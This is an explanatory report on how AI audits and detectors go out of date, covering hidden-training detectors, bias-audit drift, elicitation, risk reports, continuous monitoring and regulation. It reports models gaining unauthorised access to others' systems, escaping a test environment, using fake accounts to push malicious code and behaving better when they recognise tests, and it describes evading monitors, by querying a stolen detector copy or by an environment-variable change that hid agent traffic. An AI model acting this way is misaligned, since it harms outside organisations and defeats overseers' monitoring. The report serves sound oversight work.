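A defender who randomises can stay partly unpredictable even to an adversary who knows the design. In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) modelled a game in which the defender draws a classifier at random and the adversary doesn't know which one they will face. To have the same chance of getting through as against a fixed classifier, the adversary has to change each item more, which usually makes the item less effective. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDFs, the randomised classifiers achieved a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than existing secure classifiers, even against attacks that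 the design hadn't anticipated.

In that game, however, the two sides choose at the same time, and the adversary gets no practice. Sethi and colleagues simulated an adversary who probed the detector first, and found that randomised detectors, as well as strict and complex ones, still leaked enough information for the adversary to produce attacks that were hard to distinguish from legitimate items.

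The example with 1,024 changes shows why random answers give only limited protection. Suppose the filter has an independent 80% chance of giving the correct verdict on each query. An adversary who submits each version 15 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99.6% of the time, and will get all ten steps right about 96% of the time. The search now takes 150 queries instead of 10. That is almost three years if the operator allows one query a week, but the difference hardly matters without a rate limit. The filter also gives the wrong verdict on a fifth of everyone's mail. Randomising *when* a check takes place avoids these added errors, because each verdict can still be as accurate as the detector allows.

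### Retraining between rounds

The searches in Lowd and Meek and in Nelson and colleagues depend on old answers remaining true. If the adversary gets one answer a week and the operator replaces the filter every four weeks, four answers reduce the 1,024 possible positions to 64, and then the boundary moves. The adversary's progress therefore depends on how many answers it can collect from each version of the detector. But a small update may move the boundary only slightly, which lets the adversary resume the search close to where it stopped.

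In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured the effect of retraining over five rounds. Some proposals for regulating AI would require developers to report large training runs, so a regulator would need to know whether a company's chips were training a model. Their detector reads only routine measurements from each chip once a second, such as power use, temperature and memory use, and doesn't see the code or the data. On 1,404 runs across nine kinds of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

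In each round, the researchers devised new ways to disguise training and then retrained the detector. The table shows the share of disguised training that the detector caught, from the most successful disguise to the least.

| Round | New disguises | Before retraining | After retraining, on disguises it had seen | After retraining, on a disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
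| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with ordinary use of a model | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining several disguises | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading the work across chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the detector's internals | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

Once the detector had trained on examples of a disguise, that disguise stopped working. Retraining also helped with unfamiliar disguises, but the last column probably overstates how well the detector would do against a completely new idea. For those figures, the researchers left out one disguise at a time and trained on all the others, including those from the same round. A real defender facing a new kind of disguise has no such examples. The "before retraining" column is closer to that situation, and its lowest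 figures are poor.

Four rounds of improvement raised the lowest detection rate before retraining to 71%, but in the fifth round, when the adversary could examine the detector, it fell back to 6%. In one disguise, the adversary ran a copy of the detector during training and switched to other work whenever the copy flagged the activity as suspicious, which in effect allowed unlimited private queries. Rahman and Tajdari describe this as a disaster scenario in which a developer has stolen the regulator's detector, but attackers normally have this kind of access to antivirus software.

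The same researchers devised the disguises and built the detector, so a determined company might find disguises they didn't think of. The detector also had a false positive rate of about 3%, which would produce many false alarms in a data centre where hidden training was rare.

The defender has one advantage that retraining can't provide. For the same amount of text, training a model takes about three times as much computation as running it, and the extra computation uses energy. A developer can spread this work out or do less of it, but can't train the model without it. In Lowd and Meek's terms, changing this feature has a very high cost, so learning the detector's exact decision boundary is of limited use. The best features for a detector are ones the adversary can't change without giving up much of what they wanted.

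Retraining the detector can't stop a hidden training run that has already finished, but a regulator that stores the measurements can apply the new detector to them. The records would be small, since the detector uses nine readings a second from each chip. To stay hidden, a company that disguised its training in March would need the disguise to fool every detector built afterwards too. This would work only if the company couldn't alter the records, and Rahman and Tajdari already require tamper-resistant hardware for the live measurements.

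## How long the results of an AI model audit stay true

An audit of a commercial AI model may end up describing a model that customers no longer get, because the model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can change it or switch it off. The auditor can store the model's answers but may be unable to run new tests on the same model later, whereas a regulator that stores a chip's power readings can run a better detector on them years afterward. An audit can also be wrong about an unchanged model, because its tests missed something or because the model behaved differently in the tests than in ordinary use.

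### The same audit a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times over 13 months. Language models played a venture capitalist who read a short pitch for a language-learning tool and decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. Facchini used 36 names, chosen to suggest a gender and one of six origins. Of the six universities, three were classed as elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times.

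The rounds took place on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026, and in October 2026. They totaled 248,400 calls, most of them in the last round, which added five other pitches.

By the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available to the audit. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Facchini had used DeepSeek-V3.1 through the hosting company Together AI, which had since withdrawn it from the service the audit relied on. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available, under a dated name that should identify one fixed version.

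The table shows GPT-4.1's results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the typical spread of the amounts. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect.

| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
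| Chinese over US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Nearly all of the fall came from the American universities. The premium for Harvard over Utah dropped from €29,269 to €17,629, while those for Oxford over Sussex and Tsinghua over Harbin hardly moved. Facchini treats this breakdown as exploratory, but if it holds, an American fund that relied on the 2025 audit would have been wrong by more than the average suggests.

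The strength of the evidence for these changes depends on whether each call or each name counts as one observation. If each call counts, the smaller elite premium is unlikely to be due to chance. But each name appears in 150 calls per round, and a model may treat particular names oddly, so it's safer to count names. On that stricter test, no single effect had clearly changed, but the nine effects taken together had (p = 0.005). The study is therefore better evidence of a change in GPT-4.1's overall pattern of bias than of a change in any one row of the table.

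The prompts in the first two rounds were byte-for-byte identical, so a change in the audit's wording can't explain the difference. Facchini's best guess is version drift, perhaps from new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. But someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish a change in how the provider delivers a model from product drift, such as a silent replacement. The 2025 answers also don't include a record of which model produced them, and the evidence that it was GPT-4.1 is the program Facchini ran that day.

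In an early demonstration of drift, Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. Not all behaviour drifts, however. Facchini also cites a comparison in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers on 18 biases in managers' decisions.

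### A lasting bias of changing size

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to the successor and may assume that the old audit still roughly applies. Facchini compared each of the four models with its successor.

| Older and newer model | Elite premium in euros | Elite premium as Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
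| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

Mistral's premium fell in euros but more than doubled when measured as Cohen's d, because the newer model's amounts vary much less. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium is clear after correcting for the number of tests. For every pair except OpenAI's, the two measurements are also a year apart, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new model.

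DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much money founders received toward whether they were funded at all. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among funded founders, gave them €30,435 more. The newer one funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement, even though the total gap more than doubled. Facchini cites a similar shift on ride-sharing platforms. After the platforms changed what drivers could see in a ride request, discrimination at that stage disappeared, but researchers found it in cancellations instead.

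An audit that relies on one measure can mislead, since different measures can give different verdicts on the same system on the same day. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives. The developer replied that the tool met another definition of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk for every group.

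The direction of the elite premium was much more durable. The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. When six pitches were tested on six models in October 2026, it was clearly positive in 33 of 36 combinations, and the other three all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. But its size varied between pitches, by a factor of 1.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.7 for Mistral's model.

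Facchini explains this with a theory of evidence anchoring, which distinguishes cases by whether a property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models trained on similar data, and by whether the organisation that answers for the system also controls when the model changes. If a bias belongs to the class and the provider controls the model, the bias lasts but the evidence for it expires. Auditing a provider's successive models as a class would give evidence that stays valid when a model is replaced. Giving the customer control, through notice periods, stable versions and a record of which model gave each answer, would do the same.

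The theory is plausible, but the study is a weak test of its claims about persistence. Facchini chose the elite premium because the test needed a large effect present in all the models, so it is less surprising that this premium persisted. The premium for French names in GPT-4.1 apparently did not persist. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, and studied only one of the four cases it describes, in which the provider is in control and the bias is widespread.

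The study also has only one author and one task, and nobody checked how people perceive the names. An elite premium is not necessarily unfair, since a good degree might predict success. None of these limits justifies assuming that an old audit result applies to a new model.

Some models changed a lot in five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and nearly doubled in euros. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, although this change isn't clear when names are the unit of analysis. Its premium had also already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of one run. With one repeat per model, Facchini can't separate a lasting change from ordinary variation. An auditor who tests on one day can't either, and would do better to spread the same number of calls over several days.

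### How much warning providers give

Facchini also read the public documentation and terms of the five providers and Together AI. The table shows how much notice they promise before retiring a standard model and what happened to the models in the study.

| Company | Promised notice | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
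| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Published only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In both cases where Facchini could compare a promise with practice, the provider gave half the promised notice. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the promises covers a year, the period for which New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool. The companies can edit the documentation that contains these promises, and no contract that Facchini read guarantees a stable model. Large customers may have privately negotiated better terms.

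Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and from 8 October it sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An audit finished on the day of release would have described what customers got for eight weeks. Google announced the switch in its changelog but did not disclose it in the model's responses.

Even a pinned version, which a provider promises to keep fixed, can behave differently over time. Anthropic's promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. On 1 July 2026 it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter, so any earlier test of what the service refused would need repeating. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. Providers publish the dates when they replace or retire models, but mostly not the dates of these smaller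 changes, so a customer can't look up when an audit's results went out of date.

### Fairness at an employment agency

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model avoids most of these surprises. Its audit can still go out of date, because the people who use the system and the people it is used to assess also change.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, a public agency that finds candidates for employers. Its staff turn a vacancy into search terms, search a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. Over that period, the gap between the shares of men and women who reached a shortlist narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3.

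Shortlisting also became rarer for everyone, falling from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates would alone have halved the gap to about 3.3 points, but the gap shrank further. Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell whether the process had become fairer or a different mix of candidates and vacancies explains the rest of the narrowing. The agency kept no record of its staff's search terms, and TalentClue didn't disclose how it matches candidates. The records document no retraining or deliberate intervention, but nobody outside the vendor could rule out a change to the platform.

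An audit in 2017 would have reported a large gap and one in 2022 a small gap, and both could have been correct. The audit's own pooled figures have the same problem. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, women were shortlisted 0.786 times as often as men, just below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign. That ratio combines five years in which the overall gap was shrinking, so it may describe neither the first year nor the last. Galdón-Clavell argues for continuous evaluation alongside periodic audits. Eticas, the audit firm where Galdón-Clavell works, has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the yearly figures support it reasonably well.

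### Finding more in an unchanged model

A better test can overturn an audit's results even if the model has not changed, just as an updated antivirus engine can flag an old file it once passed. But a model has no fixed list of abilities to discover, because what it can do in a test depends on the instructions, tools, and number of attempts the tester gives it. Researchers call drawing out a model's abilities elicitation.

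Suppose a model solves a hard task in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will record a 5% success rate, while one who allows 20 independent attempts and can reliably recognise a correct answer will record 64%. Both results are accurate, but the second is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve. An audit score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of attempts.

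Adding a single sentence to a model's instructions can also change an audit's result. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) examined why OpenAI's GPT-5 seemed worse than the older GPT-4.1 at listening to people without giving unwanted advice. Such advice appeared in 35% of GPT-5's turns, compared with 18% of GPT-4.1's. The researchers reran a smaller set of 30 scenarios, twice each, with an added instruction to reflect and validate and not to advise unless asked. They concluded that this restored GPT-5 to the older model's level, so it had the ability all along but didn't use it by default.

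That experiment is small and concerns a harmless skill. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) found a similar difference between what models do by default and what they can do. When explicitly asked to, three models broke ordinary cause and effect in their story and problem solutions in 80% to 87% of attempts, although standard prompts had not revealed this ability. The paper warns that its extraction method is a limited measure of ability. Neither experiment is a full re-audit of an old model with newer methods, but both show why an auditor should record whether a test measured what a model does by default or what it can do, because a model that never does something by default may still do it when asked.

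Newer searches can also find more in old records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a filter had flagged for signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic could correct the narrow scope of its first search only because it had kept the records.

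Sometimes a later discovery about a safeguard changes a risk rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, describes how Anthropic revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risks after finding an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that the rating had relied on. Classifiers are programs that screen for dangerous requests.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once a model solves nearly every task, the test can't show whether its successor is a little better or far better. The same commentary reports that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Rerunning last year's test on schedule would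 then give a reassuringly steady score even if models had become far more capable.

### When a model recognises the test

Better elicitation assumes that the model is trying, or at least behaving as it normally would. If the model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, the audit's result was never true of ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

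An improvement in test results is hard to interpret when a model may recognize that it is being tested. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested.

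The second explanation could produce a misleading trend. Suppose two models each do something harmful in 2% of the situations they take to be real, and never in those they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises half of the tests, the audit records a harm rate of 1%. If the newer one recognises seven in eight, the audit records 0.25%. The newer model looks four times safer even though customers face the same risk from both.

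A clean result is also less informative if the model can recognise tests. If an auditor runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in normal use, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. The auditor can't simply make this correction, because nobody knows how many tests the model recognised.

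A test can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be in use, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a target it would leave alone if it thought the target was real. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The incidents also undermined the auditor's assumption that a simulated setting is harmless, since Claude entered systems that belonged to other people.

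Tests that more closely resemble ordinary work would help, but a more basic problem is that developers also train models to do well on tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra sees no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and thinks it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk, even over a period of months.

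### What an audit can still establish

An audit before release can still answer a narrow question in time for a decision. In September 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks and 10 business days of access. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR did not assess the model's alignment or whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, so the result is not a general certificate of safety.

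METR has also reviewed Anthropic's broader arguments about risk. Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

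The reason for a verdict affects how long people can rely on it. If a model is judged safe because it can't do much damage, the verdict may hold for that model and for weaker ones, unless better elicitation reveals dangerous abilities or new tools add them. It doesn't apply to a more capable successor. A verdict based on well-understood alignment training might, but METR didn't find the evidence for that good enough.

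Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing. The reviewers still learned from examples left out of the public version, which led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access when it reviewed another part of the same report, on the risks of automating AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November, when the report was less than three months old. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt precautions before the danger is serious, so finding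 out late whether models have crossed it is much less useful, even if the overall verdict of low risk was right.

Anthropic has tried to define in advance which models its assessments cover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that Anthropic also meant to apply to future models within a stated scope. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. Stating the scope is sensible because it lets readers check whether an old result covers a new model, but it doesn't ensure that the result is right. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A capability limit also works only if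 someone can measure capability well enough to tell whether a new model falls within it.

An old audit is also useful as a baseline. Facchini could detect the change in GPT-4.1 only because the exact prompts from the first round had been saved. The main gap in that evidence is the missing record of the model's identity. OpenAI plans to shut GPT-4.1 down on 14 January 2027, after which nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the test. Preparing for an outside review can also expose what an internal check missed. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had overlooked.

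## Keeping an audit of an AI model current

Facchini's audit had no record of which model gave the 2025 answers. An auditor can avoid this kind of problem by deciding, before the first test, what would make the result out of date and how to detect it.

### Setting up the audit

1. Fix the model. Use a dated version if the provider offers one, and save the prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards used in the tests.
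2. Log which version answered. Store the model name that the provider returns with each answer, and the date, both in the tests and in service.
3. List the assumptions on which the conclusion rests.
4. Name the triggers that void the conclusion, and give someone the job of watching for each.
5. Choose which tests to repeat on a schedule and what to watch all the time.

The first two steps are not enough when the provider holds the model, because a pinned version can still drift and the provider may not announce a redirect. An easy safeguard is to save a few dozen of the audit's prompts and send them to the model every day. These are too few to replace the audit, but a sudden shift in the answers is a good reason to rerun it. The auditor first has to learn how much the answers vary in an ordinary week, or random variation will cause false alarms.

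People often don't write down an audit's assumptions because they seem too obvious. An audit of a customer-service agent, for example, might assume that an employee approves every large refund. If the company later drops that rule, the audit no longer describes the system, even if the model hasn't changed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want every certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers reach the model.

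*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests useful triggers for updating an audit, including a large gain in capability, new tools, more computation per answer, changes to monitoring or permissions, a serious incident, and evidence that a safeguard has failed. It points out that only the developer can see many of these events. A customer therefore needs a contract that requires notice of them, with the daily prompts as a backup.

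A change to the model needn't void the whole audit. Risk-Based Evaluability Design (*R-BED*) is a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate and for how long. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, and the size of a change determines what happens to that evidence (Srivastava, 2026).

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
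|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the old result for a new decision until someone has rerun the test, although the system can keep operating until a set deadline.

Srivastava gives the example of an invented agent that answers customers and issues refunds. A major change of model invalidates the tests of whether the agent can exceed the refund limit. The tests of whether it can show one customer another's data need rerunning, and a drill of the monitoring system needs a review. A separate drill that timed the detection of problems stays valid because it never depended on the model. After a minor update to the model, only one of the four pieces of evidence needs a retest and one needs a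 review.

This saves work only if people declare the dependencies correctly and can tell a minor change from a major one. Customers of a hosted model often can't tell the difference. Many small patches can also add up to a large change without triggering a retest. Srivastava leaves that problem open, suggesting only that organisations set a limit on accumulated changes. Srivastava also states that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions. The table is a sensible starting point, but each organisation will have to adjust it.

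### Four activities that people call continuous monitoring

| Activity | When it happens | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or an authorisation reaches its expiry date | Whether the evidence and the authorisation are still current |
| Continuous monitoring | All the time, daily or as rarely as monthly, depending on the risk | Whether a signal has crossed a preset threshold |
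| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors work when something goes wrong |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident, a near miss or an expansion of the system's authority | Whether particular evidence still holds |

Srivastava separates these activities because an organisation can do one diligently and assume it has covered the others. Organisations are most likely to confuse monitoring with challenge, but a monitor may raise no alarms either because the system is safe or because the monitor is broken.

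In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues write that changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on) made an agent's traffic appear to come from a different program, so the monitor ignored it. A bug also left the calls of some subordinate agents unmonitored. The monitor's alerts would not have revealed either fault, because the affected traffic produced none.

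A scheduled challenge can also test the staff who approve an agent's actions. The company can add known errors to their queue and count how many they catch. Srivastava gives no credit for human approval unless it has been tested this way at a realistic workload and the reviewer can block or reverse the action.

For the most serious risks, the suggested defaults are an automatic check every day, a human review every week and a retest of the safeguards every month, with permission to operate lasting at most 90 days. For the least serious, they are a monthly check, a yearly review and retest, and permission for up to a year. These numbers are illustrations and don't come from data. The rule for when staff run out of time is more useful. Checks that nobody can carry out go on a list for management, and nobody may lower their priority to clear the backlog.

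### Certificates that lapse

Most audits end with a report that stays unchanged on a website. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lose their force automatically when an important assumption fails, because a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit can mislead within days or weeks. The auditor would keep a current record of the assumptions, and a material change would cause the certificate to be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it. A simpler version gives the certificate an expiry date.

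Each claim would also have its own schedule. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year, because these change slowly. Each training run, release or incident would trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor settings and the behaviour of the public service. A yearly audit of everything would catch changes to settings too late, while a weekly one would waste most of the effort.

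Information security and aviation already have certificates that depend on continued compliance. Such certificates are harder to apply to AI because developers update their systems far more often and behaviour can shift gradually. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as a material error, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should trigger recertification. This is the most important gap in the proposal, because the certificate would never lapse if the threshold were too high, and would lapse so often that customers stopped paying attention if it were too low.

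The arrangement also needs auditors with deep access to confidential information, and there are few such auditors. The upper two of the paper's four levels of assurance aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. Because there are so few leading AI developers, a specialist auditor could easily get more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client, which is about the level at which a firm's independence comes into question in other industries. Brundage and colleagues also warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems elsewhere, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

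### Assessors inside the company

The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. The main federal bank supervisor keeps staff permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Charnock and colleagues propose the same for AI developers, with outside assessors who would have roughly the same access as an employee doing similar work.

Their main reason is that many risks depend on how a developer uses its own models, which an outsider testing through the public interface can't see. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but those systems change constantly, and verifying that the copy matched would be hard. A permanent team could see changes as they happened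 and check that repairs still worked months later.

Charnock and colleagues also describe problems with occasional visits. A developer that chooses the date may invite assessors when it expects good results, and one that knows the date can prepare for the visit. Reviews held after an event depend on the developer to report it. Surprise inspections, which are normal in food hygiene and international nuclear safeguards, prevent this preparation, but vetting staff and arranging access at short notice is expensive.

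There have been two short trials so far. The first was METR's three weeks at Anthropic. In the second, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. They planned two days on site and needed six. They had to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model usage. The AI agents that did much of the reading were often unreliable, and the investigators couldn't query the model involved.

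A permanent team would add other costs:

- Assessors may see or overhear trade secrets that have nothing to do with their work. Company laptops and supervised rooms reduce the risk, and make on-site access safer in some ways than sending credentials over the internet.
- The developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff have to support the visitors, and evaluation groups may have to take people away from testing models before release.
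- Courts can demand what assessors write down. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and developers may fear the same.
- Assessors who work beside the same people for years may go easier on them. Rotating the assessors helps, but each new team has to learn the systems again.

For the last problem, Charnock and colleagues also suggest that assessors have their own colleagues outside the company review the findings, and that assessors wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. They want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessors would control the text, and the developer could remove only sensitive information.

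The trials show that assessors with inside access can find faults that outsiders would miss. Neither trial kept assessors on site permanently, so the case for a resident team over frequent visits still depends on experience in other industries and on how quickly AI systems change.

### Continuous internal audit

Large companies in other industries have internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses "continuous auditing" to mean that software collects evidence and tests controls automatically. The software could check every hour whether logs are complete or whether someone has gained access to a model's weights. This reveals problems sooner, and staff don't have to keep answering requests for documents.

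The paper recommends this to complement periodic audits, not replace them. Software can't judge whether a safety committee is willing to delay a profitable release. A yearly audit by people is the professional norm for high-risk areas and suits governance, which changes slowly. It doesn't suit the models themselves, because by the paper's figures major releases come about every 110 days, and a yearly audit would examine roughly one in three.

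Quarterly audits would keep up better, but they are rare even in dangerous industries because each one takes weeks of preparation and interviews. Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the riskiest areas and for the period after a serious incident. An unplanned review can give a narrower answer in six to eight weeks, which is quick for an audit. But Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, so even a review this quick could finish just as the model is replaced.

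Continuous auditing needs expensive software, engineers to maintain it, and skills that internal audit teams often lack. It also gathers a lot of sensitive data in one place. Somebody also has to audit the auditing software, a problem the paper calls a potential "infinite regress".

Internal auditors can see the most sensitive material without any of it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues partly agree, and think the best balance is an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists for important reviews.

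A developer could use all three arrangements, with software to monitor the fast-changing controls, resident assessors to test whether that software can be fooled, and a certificate to show the public when the conclusions have lapsed. A business that only buys access to a model can't place anyone at the developer, so it has to rely on its own logs, its daily prompts, its contract and whatever the developer's auditors publish.

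### What the law requires

| Rule | On a schedule | After an event | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Collect and analyse performance data throughout a high-risk system's life | Not the basis of this duty | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Update the risk report on the most capable models every six months, with exceptions | Update the report when something materially undermines it | Voluntary; the legal duties behind it have applied since 2 August 2025 |
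| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent bias audit of hiring tools every year | None | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California, SB 53 | Review the safety framework yearly; summarise risks from internal use, by default every three months | Report on new or substantially modified models, and on serious incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York State, RAISE Act | Review the safety framework yearly | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due on 1 January 2027 |

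Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring continuous monitoring. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, must follow a written plan for checking that the system still complies with the Act. This requirement was due to start in August 2026 for uses like these, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone it to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date moved to August 2028. The Article doesn't cover general-purpose models themselves, so a company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model has to monitor the tool.

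Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and signing the code of practice is one way to meet them. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The code handles planned changes well. If a developer makes a change to a model that undermines its risk report, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have stayed the same. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, and Gomez and colleagues note that it requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking the whole process.

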